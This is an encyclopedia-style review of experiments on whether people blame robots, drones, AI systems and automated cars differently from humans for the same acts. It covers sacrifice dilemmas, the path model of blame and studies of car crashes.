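# Do people judge machine wrongdoing by the same standards as human wrongdoing?

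## How people judge wrongdoing, and how the comparison with machines is tested

Moral psychologists study how people decide what is right or wrong and whom to blame. Those who study machine wrongdoing mainly want to know whether people judge a robot, an automated car or another AI system by the same standards as a human who does the same thing. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first experiments to compare the two directly, using a dilemma about sacrificing one person for others. Later researchers have disagreed about the answer. In research on driving, for example, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite one team that found less blame for the automated driver and another that found more, in different situations. Knowing how the experiments work and how people judge one another helps make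 sense of such disagreements.

### One story, two agents

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) introduced Alice to one group of people as a human and to another as a machine, then gave both groups the same story, word for word. Alice is operating an excavator to dig up a site for a new building and digs through a grave without knowing about it or noticing it. Human remains later turn up. Both groups rated how morally wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was on five-point scales.

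Zhang and colleagues ran an agent-swap experiment, in which participants read the same story with either a human or a machine as the one who acts. The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should differ, apart from chance, only in the kind of agent they read about. They recruited 719 British participants, kept 625 after discarding careless answers, and gave each of them nine stories. In one, Alice, the human or machine agent, swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control of the vehicle and seriously injures a pedestrian. In another, Alice gives women lower pay rises than men. Each participant read about only one kind of Alice, so nobody could compare the two versions and give matching answers to look fair.

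Such a design fixes the act, the setting, the outcome and the wording, but not what readers imagine. Someone who thinks Alice is a machine may picture sensors that probe the soil, while someone who thinks she is human may picture a woman peering through a windscreen. The story is compatible with both pictures, so a difference in ratings could come from the pictures alone.

### What researchers ask

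Researchers in this field ask people to make several different judgments, which are easily mistaken for measures of the same disapproval.

| Measure | Typical question | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility (a norm judgment) | Is it permissible to do this? Should the agent do it? | A possible action, usually before anyone takes it |
| Wrongness | How wrong was the agent's behaviour? | An action, usually an intentional one |
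| Blame | How much blame does the agent deserve? | The agent, in light of the action, its outcome and the agent's state of mind |
| Intention | How intentional was the action? | The agent's state of mind |
| Punishment | How much punishment does the agent deserve? | What should happen to the agent |

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) gives an example in which judgments of wrongness and punishment differ widely. Hal and Peter drink at the same bar, drive away drunk and lose control on the same slick roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. The two seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet under the Massachusetts law that Cushman cites, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. A researcher might find no difference between the men by asking only about wrongness, but would find a very large one by asking only about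 punishment. The same can happen when a researcher compares a human driver with a machine.

Even judgments of permissibility and wrongness can fail to match, although the two sound like opposites. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) gives an example from the 2015 dilemma study. Participants considered a runaway train that someone could switch to another track, where it would kill one person instead of several. When asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes and 35% did not. But when another group learned that the person had switched the train, 49% called the decision morally wrong. Other researchers have found nearly identical ratings for the two questions. Malle suspects that this is because they asked about acts already done and used graded scales for something people treat as a yes-or-no matter. The evidence for a gap between wrongness and blame is stronger.

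The questions also differ in how much they require people to know about the agent's mind. According to Voiklis and Malle in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, people judge permissibility mostly by comparing a kind of action with a rule. For wrongness they rely more on what the agent had in mind, and for blame they combine all of this information. Any uncertainty about what goes on inside a machine should therefore disturb people's judgments of blame more than their judgments of permissibility.

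### Accidents, failed attempts and the human baseline

To compare how people judge machines and humans, we first need to know how people judge each other. Cushman separated the factors in these judgments using short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the piece. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the heat would reach it, and whether the partner was burned or happened to let go in time. Combining these factors gives eight versions, which Cushman wrote for each of eight settings. One group of participants rated wrongness and a separate group rated blame.

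The agent's beliefs accounted for 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings, the agent's desires for 21%, and the outcome for only 3%. For blame ratings, beliefs accounted for 50%, desires for 13%, and the outcome for 22%. Beliefs had the largest share in both, but the outcome's share was about seven times as large for blame as for wrongness.

Psychologists often study how intention and outcome affect moral judgment by comparing four cases: harmless acts with innocent intentions, accidental harm, failed attempts to harm, and successful intentional harm. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, the average permissibility rating was 5.86 for harmless acts, 3.48 for accidents, 2.32 for failed attempts and 1.29 for successful harm. People thus judged trying and failing to hurt someone as less permissible than hurting someone by accident. Malle reports the same order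 for wrongness and blame.

In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) measured how strongly judgments of intention and outcome predict blame, and extended the comparison to praise. In their first experiment, 623 participants, mostly in their early twenties, read six stories about harm and rated how intentional the harm was, how bad the outcome was and how much blame the protagonist deserved. On a standardized scale, intention predicted blame with a weight of 0.70 and outcome with a weight of 0.26, each estimated with the other held fixed. For praise, which they tested on 628 people with stories about helping, outcome had the larger weight, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for intention.

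These weights vary with the judge's perspective and the severity of the harm. When Li and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves as the victim, the weight of the outcome in blame (0.52) exceeded that of intention (0.40). For onlookers, the weight of intention fell from 0.53 for minor harm to 0.33 for severe harm, while the weight of the outcome barely changed. The finding on praise is less certain, because onlookers in a later experiment gave intention and outcome about equal weight when they praised someone. The rule that blame depends mainly on intention therefore applies to onlookers, and it holds best when the harm is small. Participants who read about Alice are also onlookers, but the harm in their stories ranges from a ruined flag to a drowned town.

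To explain why the outcome of an accident adds to blame even when the agent meant no harm, Cushman proposes that people run two processes side by side. One starts from an action and examines the state of mind behind it. The other starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, and it affects blame and punishment but hardly affects judgments of wrongness. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) describe a rival explanation in *Mental states*, in which people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the agent could and should have taken more care, and blame the agent for that negligence. The evidence supports a mixture of the two. People infer more negligence when the harm is worse, but a bad outcome raises punishment in particular even after researchers account for the inferred negligence.

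If blame for accidents comes from a search for causes, people should blame a machine that causes harm much as they would blame a human. But if it comes from inferred carelessness, their blame of a machine should depend on what care they think it can take.

### The path model of blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out the account of blame that many of the machine studies draw on. They call it the path model because the information a person looks for at each step depends on the answer at the previous one. The story of the falling tree can illustrate this.

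Blame starts when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as a pedestrian lying injured on the pavement. The observer then considers whether an agent caused it. If a tree had fallen on the pedestrian, the observer might feel sad or angry but would have nobody to blame. If a driver caused the injury by swerving, the observer could blame her, but only if they also think she can understand norms and adjust her behaviour to them. This requirement is why people blame infants little or not at all.

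The observer next judges intentionality, or whether the driver injured the pedestrian on purpose. If the observer thinks she did, the driver's reasons determine how much blame she deserves. A selfish or vengeful motive raises blame, while a belief that she was under threat, or a wish to prevent something worse, can lower it almost to nothing.

If the observer thinks the injury was unintentional, the driver's reasons no longer matter. In the model, people blame an agent for an accident only if they think the agent both should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Observers usually know without having to think that the driver should have, since drivers have a duty not to hit pedestrians. Whether she could have depends on whether she was mentally able to foresee that swerving would send the car onto the pavement, and physically able to do anything else.

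This order is a default, and people can skip steps. Someone who already knows why an agent acted, for example, doesn't need to work out whether the act was intentional. But Malle reports that people who have to ask for missing facts generally ask in this order. The evidence is weaker for some steps, such as obligation, which few experiments test directly because the agent in most stories plainly has the duty in question. The psychologist Mark Alicke proposes a competing theory, in which people quickly disapprove first and their disapproval then influences what they conclude about cause and intent. Malle considers the evidence for this theory mostly indirect, though he grants that there is plenty of room for bias when people must imagine what an agent could have known.

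Replacing a human with a machine could change the verdict at any point on the path. Observers may doubt that a machine can understand norms or intend anything. They may also accept different reasons for its actions, hold it to stricter duties, or assume it reacts faster than any human driver. Nguyen and colleagues applied the model to accidents that involve generative AI. They turned causation, obligation and capacity into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system, and found that the answers reliably predicted how people ranked the three by fault.

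### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Whether people think a machine can be blamed depends on what kind of mind, if any, they think it has. Psychologists commonly describe these impressions along two dimensions. Perceived agency is how far people think an entity can plan, control itself and act. Perceived experience is how far they think it can feel things such as pain or fear. Zhang and colleagues measured perceived agency by asking whether Alice could restrain herself, tell right from wrong and remember things. They measured perceived experience by asking whether she could feel afraid, was aware of things and had a personality.

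Earlier work found that people rate humans high on both agency and experience (the capacity to feel), and machines in the middle on agency and low on experience. People tend to hold an entity more responsible for its actions the more agency they see in it, and to think it has a stronger claim to protection the more they think it can feel.

Perceived agency and perceived experience are people's opinions of a machine, so a machine can score high on perceived agency because of how someone described it. Zhang and colleagues changed a few words to describe the machine version of Alice in four ways, with high or low agency and high or low experience. This let them test whether people judged the machine more like a human when they thought its mind was more like a human's.

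### What a double standard could mean

People have a moral double standard if they judge the same act differently depending only on who did it. Suppose that readers of the excavator story rate the digging as more wrong when Alice is a machine. That difference alone wouldn't show a double standard, because the ratings could differ for three separate reasons.

Readers may apply different norms to humans and machines. For example, they might think that a human operator need only watch the ground, whereas a machine should scan it before digging. Researchers can test for this by first asking readers what the agent should do, then telling them what it did.

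Readers may also agree on the norm and the facts but weigh the facts differently. For example, they may think the damage equally bad and equally unintended in both versions but count it more heavily against the machine. Researchers test for this by fitting an equation, called a moral function, that predicts wrongness ratings from ratings of harm and intention, and then comparing the weights for the two agents.

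Readers may also hold different beliefs about the facts. They learn that Alice did not notice the grave, but not whether she had a map of old burial sites, and they may assume that a machine would have one. Strictly, only different norms and different weights count as different standards. A reader who blames the machine because she assumes it had a map, and would blame a human with the same map just as much, applies one standard to what she believes are two different cases.

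People also judge members of their own group and of rival groups differently, either by weighing the same facts differently or by holding different beliefs about what happened. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which strongly partisan Americans learned that someone had broken a rule by accident or for a good reason. Participants gave the excuse less weight when the wrongdoer belonged to the other political side, so it reduced their blame less. In another study, participants given identical information believed that members of a rival group had acted more intentionally than members of their own.

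A difference in blame does not by itself show which of the three caused it. In later dilemma experiments that Malle reviews, participants accepted different justifications from humans and machines, and their blame differed accordingly, but their answers about what each agent should do did not follow the same pattern. Beliefs also need to be measured separately, so *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) studied whether people attribute *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires, to AI systems, as well as whether they blame them.

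Applying different standards can be justified. People expect more of those in senior positions and blame them more when something goes wrong, and few would call that unfair. There may also be a good argument for holding an excavating machine to a stricter duty of care than a human operator.

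## Sacrifice dilemmas: the first comparisons of robots and humans, from 2015

The first agent-swap experiments used a version of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway train kills one person but saves several others. Philosophers call diverting the train utilitarian because it saves the most lives, and refusing to divert it deontological because it follows a duty not to kill, whatever the consequences. If people expect a robot to save the most lives and a human to follow that duty, they should judge the two differently in this dilemma.

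### The runaway mine train

Malle and colleagues moved the dilemma into a coal mine, where a robot could plausibly do a repairman's job. The agent is a repairman in one version and an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in the other. While inspecting a rail switch, the agent sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the agent switches it onto a side rail, where it would kill a single miner who is working with a headset on against the noise of a power tool. Researchers ask about permissibility before they reveal what the agent decided. Afterwards, they ask about wrongness and about blame, which is rated on a scale from 0 to 100.

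The team ran two online experiments with 316 people in total and reported that participants expected the robot more strongly than they expected the human to sacrifice one miner to save four, and blamed it more when it did not. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle report that when the agent switched the train, 13% of participants called the robot's decision wrong, compared with 49% for the human repairman's. When the agent did not switch the train, 30% called the robot's decision wrong and 15% the repairman's. The robot received an average of 40 points of blame for switching and 29 for not switching, while the repairman received 60 and 12.

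People blamed a man about five times as much for flipping a switch that killed one miner and saved four as for letting the four die, even though most people call flipping it permissible. The choice made much less difference to how much they blamed a robot.

The evidence about norms was weaker. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) re-examined the permissibility answers of 127 participants in the first experiment. Of those who read about the robot, 73.5% found the switch permissible, compared with 65.4% of those who read about the human. If people held both agents to the same norm, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.36), so the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. Malle and colleagues' 2015 paper has "Different Moral Norms" in its subtitle, but its clearest evidence came from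 judgments of decisions the agent had already made.

### What the robot looks like

People who read the words "repair robot" may picture a box on wheels or a figure with a face. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz (2016) added drawings to the mine story to test whether the robot's appearance affects people's judgments. The four agents were a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot and a stationary AI that watches the trains through surveillance cameras. The text about the two robots was identical.

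In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, participants gave the mechanical robot 31.4 points of blame for leaving the train alone and 24.0 for diverting it. They gave the human 27.8 for leaving it alone and 47.9 for diverting it. The humanoid robot and the AI, like the human, received more blame for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find the sacrifice more acceptable in a robot than in a human, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

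To support that conclusion, the two robots should differ significantly from each other, but they did not (p = 0.11). The gap between the human and the mechanical robot also depended on a few words. It appeared when the agent decided whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", but disappeared when the text instead read "direct the train toward the single miner".

A second experiment, with 941 people, failed to reproduce the pattern even with the neutral wording; participants blamed every agent more for acting than for holding back. In a third, 423 people read a new version in which the agent can open a chute and drop a heavy cart in front of the train. Without a picture, participants gave the human 53.0 points of blame for acting and 22.3 for holding back, and gave the robot 26.4 in both cases. With pictures, the mechanical robot again differed from the human in the expected direction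 (p = 0.08), but the humanoid robot did not. Malle and Scheutz reported the failure in full and argued that such a small effect will sometimes fail to appear. None of the three experiments reproduced the 2015 difference in judgments of wrongness, so from then on the finding was mainly about blame.

Looking human does not always help a robot. Laakasuo and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, compared a human with robots of varying uncanniness, including a very humanlike one called iClooney. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people judged the humanoid robots' decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. The two teams may both be right, since judging a decision is different from blaming the agent who made it. But Laakasuo's result makes it harder to believe that a human shape simply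 leads people to treat a robot as a human.

### A pilot with orders

In the mine dilemma, people blamed the robot more than the human for not intervening, which could mean they want robots to sacrifice the few for the many. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) tested this idea with a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

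In two of the three studies, participants said what the agent should do before they learned what it did. The share who said it should launch was 83.0% for the pilot, 83.1% for the AI and 80.0% for the drone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Blame still differed, and in the opposite direction from the mine dilemma. People blamed the human more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. In the first study, with 720 people, after the researchers subtracted the overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. In a second study, with 549 people, the figure was 9.6 points in each direction.

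A general preference for utilitarian machines cannot explain this reversal. Malle and colleagues propose that people accept different justifications from a pilot and a machine. The pilot belongs to a chain of command, so he can say he was following orders if he launches, but he has defied his commanders if he cancels. Readers are less inclined to think of a drone as having superiors, so they give less weight to both the excuse and the charge of disobedience.

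If that is right, changing the agent's place in the chain of command should change the blame. In the third study, with 556 people, the pilot in one version checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the authorized pilot only 8.5 points more. The shift fits the explanation, though it was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also dropped the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. This is weaker support, because removing the word only indirectly suggests that the drone is under command.

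Many participants would not accept a machine as a moral agent. In the first study, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone objected that it was only a machine, or said something similar, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The analysis therefore compares nearly everyone who read about the pilot with the roughly half of drone readers who were willing to judge the drone, and random assignment no longer guarantees that these two groups are alike. The researchers argue that most of the people they left out gave the machine little or no blame whatever it did, so including them would lower the machine's average blame without changing the difference between launching and cancelling.

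### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues wanted to know whether the blame pattern depends on American ideas about robots. They expected blame to vary less between cultures than norms do, because blame depends on widely shared ways of reasoning about causes and minds. Earlier researchers had found that people in Japan were somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person to save several, and had linked this to the stability of social relationships there. Since people have no long-standing relationships with a repair robot, the team predicted that Japanese participants would be more willing to let a robot make the sacrifice than a human.

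In a first experiment with 503 Japanese participants, 64.7% found it permissible for the robot to switch the train, and 54.8% found it permissible for the human. A second experiment used the chute story in Japan and the United States at the same time, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the analysis. In Japan, 50.6% found the action permissible for the robot and 39.7% for the human. In the United States, the figures were 54.8% and 56.8%, which is no real difference.

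Blame was more alike in the two countries. The table compares these experiments with the earlier mine studies, on the same 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Human acts | Robot acts | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, no picture | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
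| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In each of these experiments, people blamed the robot more than the human for not acting, though only by about four points in 2016. Up to 2016, they blamed the human at least 20 points more than the robot for acting, but in 2021 they blamed the two about equally.

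Part of the reason may be how the researchers treated people who refuse to blame a robot. These people often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame for both decisions. The 2016 averages include them, but the 2021 averages don't. Including them could make participants look lenient towards robots that act, while excluding them could make participants with the same opinions look harsh towards robots that hold back.

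In the second experiment, the extra blame for a robot that held back was larger in Japan than in the United States, and it was not significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller American sample, and point to earlier American studies with more than 3,000 people in total. In those studies, people blamed the robot and the human differently only when the agent held back, and the norms they applied to the two were indistinguishable. The average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

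Japanese participants were more willing than Americans to morally judge a robot. In the second experiment, 18.7% of Japanese participants who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with 25.1% of Americans. Japanese participants also rated robots higher on perceived agency and experience, but neither rating predicted the differences between the countries in norms or in willingness to judge the robot.

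### When the dilemma changes

In the original mine story, the miner on the side rail dies as a side effect, because the side rail is long and the train would slow down there even if the rail were empty. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the miner is what slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others. Among 199 participants, 36% called it wrong to act and 16% called it wrong to hold back. Average blame was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for holding back. It made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot.

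Scheutz and Malle suggest that people judge robots and humans alike when the killing is instrumental. However, their text has the agent decide whether to direct the train "toward the single miner". The same wording removed the difference between robots and humans in the 2016 experiment with pictures, where the death was still a side effect. Scheutz and Malle also stressed the saving of lives more than the 2015 story had. Any of these changes could have produced the result. The order of the questions mattered too, as 24% of participants called the robot's act wrong after judging a human who did the same thing, compared with 33% of those who judged the robot first.

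The best-known dilemma about using someone as a means is the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Chu and Liu, in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), asked what humans and robots should do in this case and in the trolley case. Participants wanted both to save the larger number in the trolley case. In the footbridge case, more participants thought a robot should act than thought a human should.

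*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one that wrote about Alice, found no such gap. In the first experiment, 195 undergraduates with an average age of 19 read a trolley story about a human or an AI, according to The Debrief's *An Ethical Dilemma*. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports that their average ratings of permissibility and wrongness were the same for both agents. In a second experiment, participants condemned pushing the person off the bridge, whether a human or an AI did it. Chu and Liu found a difference in norms when they asked what the agent should do, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked people to rate decisions. People may think that a robot ought to push and still be appalled when it does, but nobody has shown that this explains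 the disagreement.

In all these stories the agent can avoid harming anyone itself by doing nothing. Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed that option in eight experiments with 3,752 people. Their agent must rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, describes the setting as an emergency at sea caused by two drunk people. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the one innocent person than when it saved the two culprits. They did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for either choice.

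A robot that only counted lives would save the two, so the preference for robots that sacrifice one to save four does not extend to saving the larger number in every case. Laakasuo also notes that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, although they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. People seem to object to particular decisions by machines, and their objections do not follow a consistent utilitarian or deontological standard.

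### Thirteen studies and a new test of the norm

In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues published thirteen studies under the title *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. According to Chen and Xie's summary in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), the studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas, and that the distinctive difference is that people blame humans less than robots for inaction. The researchers who first reported different norms thus found the difference in blame again, but no longer found a general difference in norms.

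Chen and Xie then tested the norms on 1,002 American adults in August 2025, having preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses. They used four versions of the mine train dilemma. In the first three, participants judged a repairman, a robot, or a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. In the fourth, the robot was at the switch but participants judged the engineers, saying whether it was permissible to program the robot to divert the train and whether the engineers should do so.

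| Agent that participants judged | Act is permissible | Agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The permissibility figures were identical for the repairman and the robot. On what the agent should do, the robot's figure was 5.6 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143). These results do not establish that people hold the two to the same norm. With about 250 people in each version, the true gap on what the agent should do could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points higher for the repairman to 13 points higher for the robot. The true permissibility figures could also differ by about 8 points in either direction, which is roughly the gap in the first 2015 experiment. Ruling out a difference of that size would require a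 much larger sample.

The two questions also measure slightly different things. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said the agent should do it. Chen and Xie suggest that such people see the killing as both forbidden and the best available option.

Mentioning the engineers who programmed the robot had a clearer effect. The programmed robot scored 9.2 points lower on whether the sacrifice was permissible (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points lower on whether it should make the sacrifice (p = 0.008) than the plain robot, whose programming went unmentioned. It scored lower than the repairman by about as much on permissibility, but the 4.8-point gap on whether each should make the sacrifice was not significant. People were also 13.4 points less likely to say that the engineers should program the sacrifice than that the plain robot should carry it out.

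Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may find it harder to accept a sacrifice when programming makes it a rule for future cases than when it is a single, exceptional decision. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. A language model sorted the participants' written reasons, and 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected to a robot making life-and-death decisions, compared with 7.6% for the plain robot. The distinction between killing and letting die was the main reason for 14.2% of those who judged the repairman and 7.2% of those who judged the plain robot. These counts are exploratory. The story doesn't specify whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and people might blame a programmer less for behaviour the robot learned from data.

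Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, so their experiment cannot confirm or refute the finding that people blame robots more for failing to act. The mine train dilemma may also be poorly suited to revealing different norms for robots and humans. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff's argument that the kind of agent is unlikely to matter where most people already favour saving the larger number. When Kneer and Viehoff asked in 2025 how to allocate scarce resources, people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit, so they again wanted the machine to be less utilitarian. This is a value fork, a case in which people think an AI should act differently from a human in the same situation.

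### Norms, blame or excuses

For the standard dilemma, the evidence suggests that people differ in how much they blame robots and humans, rather than in the norms they apply to them. Komatsu and colleagues found that participants who had called opening the chute permissible, and then learned that the agent had left it closed, blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. Results were similar in both countries. However, these participants may have thought that a robot must open the chute while a human merely may, so this comparison alone cannot rule out a difference in norms. The drone studies provide stronger evidence on this point because their participants gave nearly the same answers about what each agent should do, yet still blamed the agents differently.

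The best explanation so far is that people accept different excuses from humans and robots. In the path model, once observers consider an act intentional, how much blame the agent deserves depends on its reasons. Diverting a train and leaving it alone are both deliberate decisions, so people can hold a human and a robot to the same norm and still accept different reasons from them. Most people can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill a man, so they partly excuse a repairman who hesitates. It is harder to imagine what would make a robot hesitate. The same explanation fits the pilot, who is blamed less for launching because he was ordered to and more for cancelling because he disobeyed.

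In the footbridge case, and in the mine case in Japan, participants gave different answers about what a human and a robot should or may do. No one had acted yet, so excuses cannot explain the difference. In these cases, participants seem to have held humans and robots to different norms.

The account is also easy to fit to results after the fact. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for inaction in the mine, but blamed the human more for cancelling in the drone story, and the researchers found a suitable excuse for each. In a stricter test, researchers would ask participants how well they understand each agent's reasons, then check whether the answers predict the gap in blame. The most direct test so far is the version in which the pilot had full authority to decide, and its result could be due to chance.

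## Car crashes: blame for drivers and automated cars, from 2018

In the sacrifice dilemmas, an agent knows what will happen either way and picks one outcome. Road crashes rarely involve such a choice. More often, a driver fails to notice something or reacts too late and kills someone by accident. In the path model, blame for unintentional harm depends on whether the agent should and could have prevented it.

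Crashes can also involve cars in which a human and a computer share the driving. In Toyota's Guardian system, a computer watches a human driver and can take over in an emergency. In Teslas running Autopilot, the computer does most of the driving and a human watches it. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across its path, killing the car's occupant. According to Tesla, neither the car nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. In March 2018, an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian whom neither the car nor its back-up driver had noticed in time. Much of the press coverage focused on the humans, including an unfounded rumour that the Tesla driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

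In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked whether people generally blame the human more than the machine for such crashes. They published an expanded version in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

### Two drivers, one error or two

In each story, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver monitors and steps in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In one version, only the secondary driver errs, by swerving from the primary driver's safe course into the pedestrian. In the other, both err, because the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve away.

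In the first study, 786 Americans each read both versions for one type of car. They rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales that the researchers combined. When only one driver erred, that driver scored about 64 points higher than the other. Whether a driver was human or a machine made a difference of 2 points, which was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

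When both drivers erred, participants blamed humans about 17 points more than machines. The gap arose because machines that shared the car with a human received less blame. A machine in the primary role received 57.2 points when a human monitored it and 68.0 when another machine did. A machine in the monitoring role received 53.4 points alongside a human and 68.0 alongside a machine. In the second study, participants gave 75.6 points to a fully automated car that had no second driver and hit the pedestrian. They gave the machine 59.5 when it drove under human supervision and 48.5 when it supervised a human.

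The team repeated the two-error comparison in five studies, with very different results for the size of the gap.

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short text | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short text | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short text, with a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

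Participants blamed the human more every time, and so did 33 of 40 demographic subgroups in the last study. But that study, which repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample, found a gap only a quarter as large. The result for the one-or-five dilemma is also fragile, because the 2018 version reported no significant difference there. The 3.6-point gap comes from the later analysis, which leaves out participants who rated the car's programmer and uses a simpler statistical model.

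Awad and colleagues concluded that the public, including jurors, may underreact to faulty automation in shared-control cars. A gap of 2.6 points, on a scale where the machine scored about 66, is little support for that prediction.

Why the human receives more blame is unclear. Awad and colleagues found that people rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, both before and after reading about the crash, so a low opinion of the machine's driving can't explain it. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, suggests that people don't yet see an automated car as an independent agent that can decide freely. But if people excused machines for that reason, they should also have excused a machine that was the only one to err, and they did not.

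### One driver at the wheel

Researchers who studied cases with a single driver have mostly found the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) described crashes that followed a mistake by either a human driver or an automated car. Some crashes happened in simple situations that most drivers handle well, and others in complex ones that demand more skill. A second study added novel situations, which a driver rarely meets and has not trained for.

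The researchers had reason to expect that blame would depend on the kind of difficulty. A computer reacts quickly, so it should cope well with a complex situation, such as a drunk person jumping into the road. It may cope badly with a novel one, such as having to cross the central line illegally because there is no other way past a stationary vehicle. People might therefore blame a machine more than a human for failing in a complex situation and less for failing in a novel one.

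They did not make that distinction. In the first study, 198 people read six stories each, and they blamed machines more than humans in both simple and complex situations. In the second, 317 people read five stories each. Averaged over both kinds of driver, blame was about 73 points per story in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants thus made allowances for difficulty, but they still blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations. The comparison for simple situations was inconclusive. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may look small on a 100-point scale and that larger samples would have given more conclusive results.

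Liu and Du called the harsher reaction to machines "blame attribution asymmetry". They described to participants a semi-automated car that crashed because of either its human driver or its automated system. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants judged the crash more severe and less acceptable when the automated system caused it, and thought the victim should receive more compensation, whether the victim was injured or killed. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-analysed one of these experiments, with 325 Chinese participants, in *Road Rage Against the Machine*. Average blame on a ten-point scale was 7.92 for the machine and 7.42 for the human.

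The human and machine versions of this experiment differed in more than who was driving. In the machine version, participants rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, so some of the extra blame may have been meant for the company. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the causes also differed, since the machine crashed because of a "malfunction" and the human because of "inattentiveness". People may well think a product that breaks is worse than a person whose mind wanders, whatever they think of machines in general.

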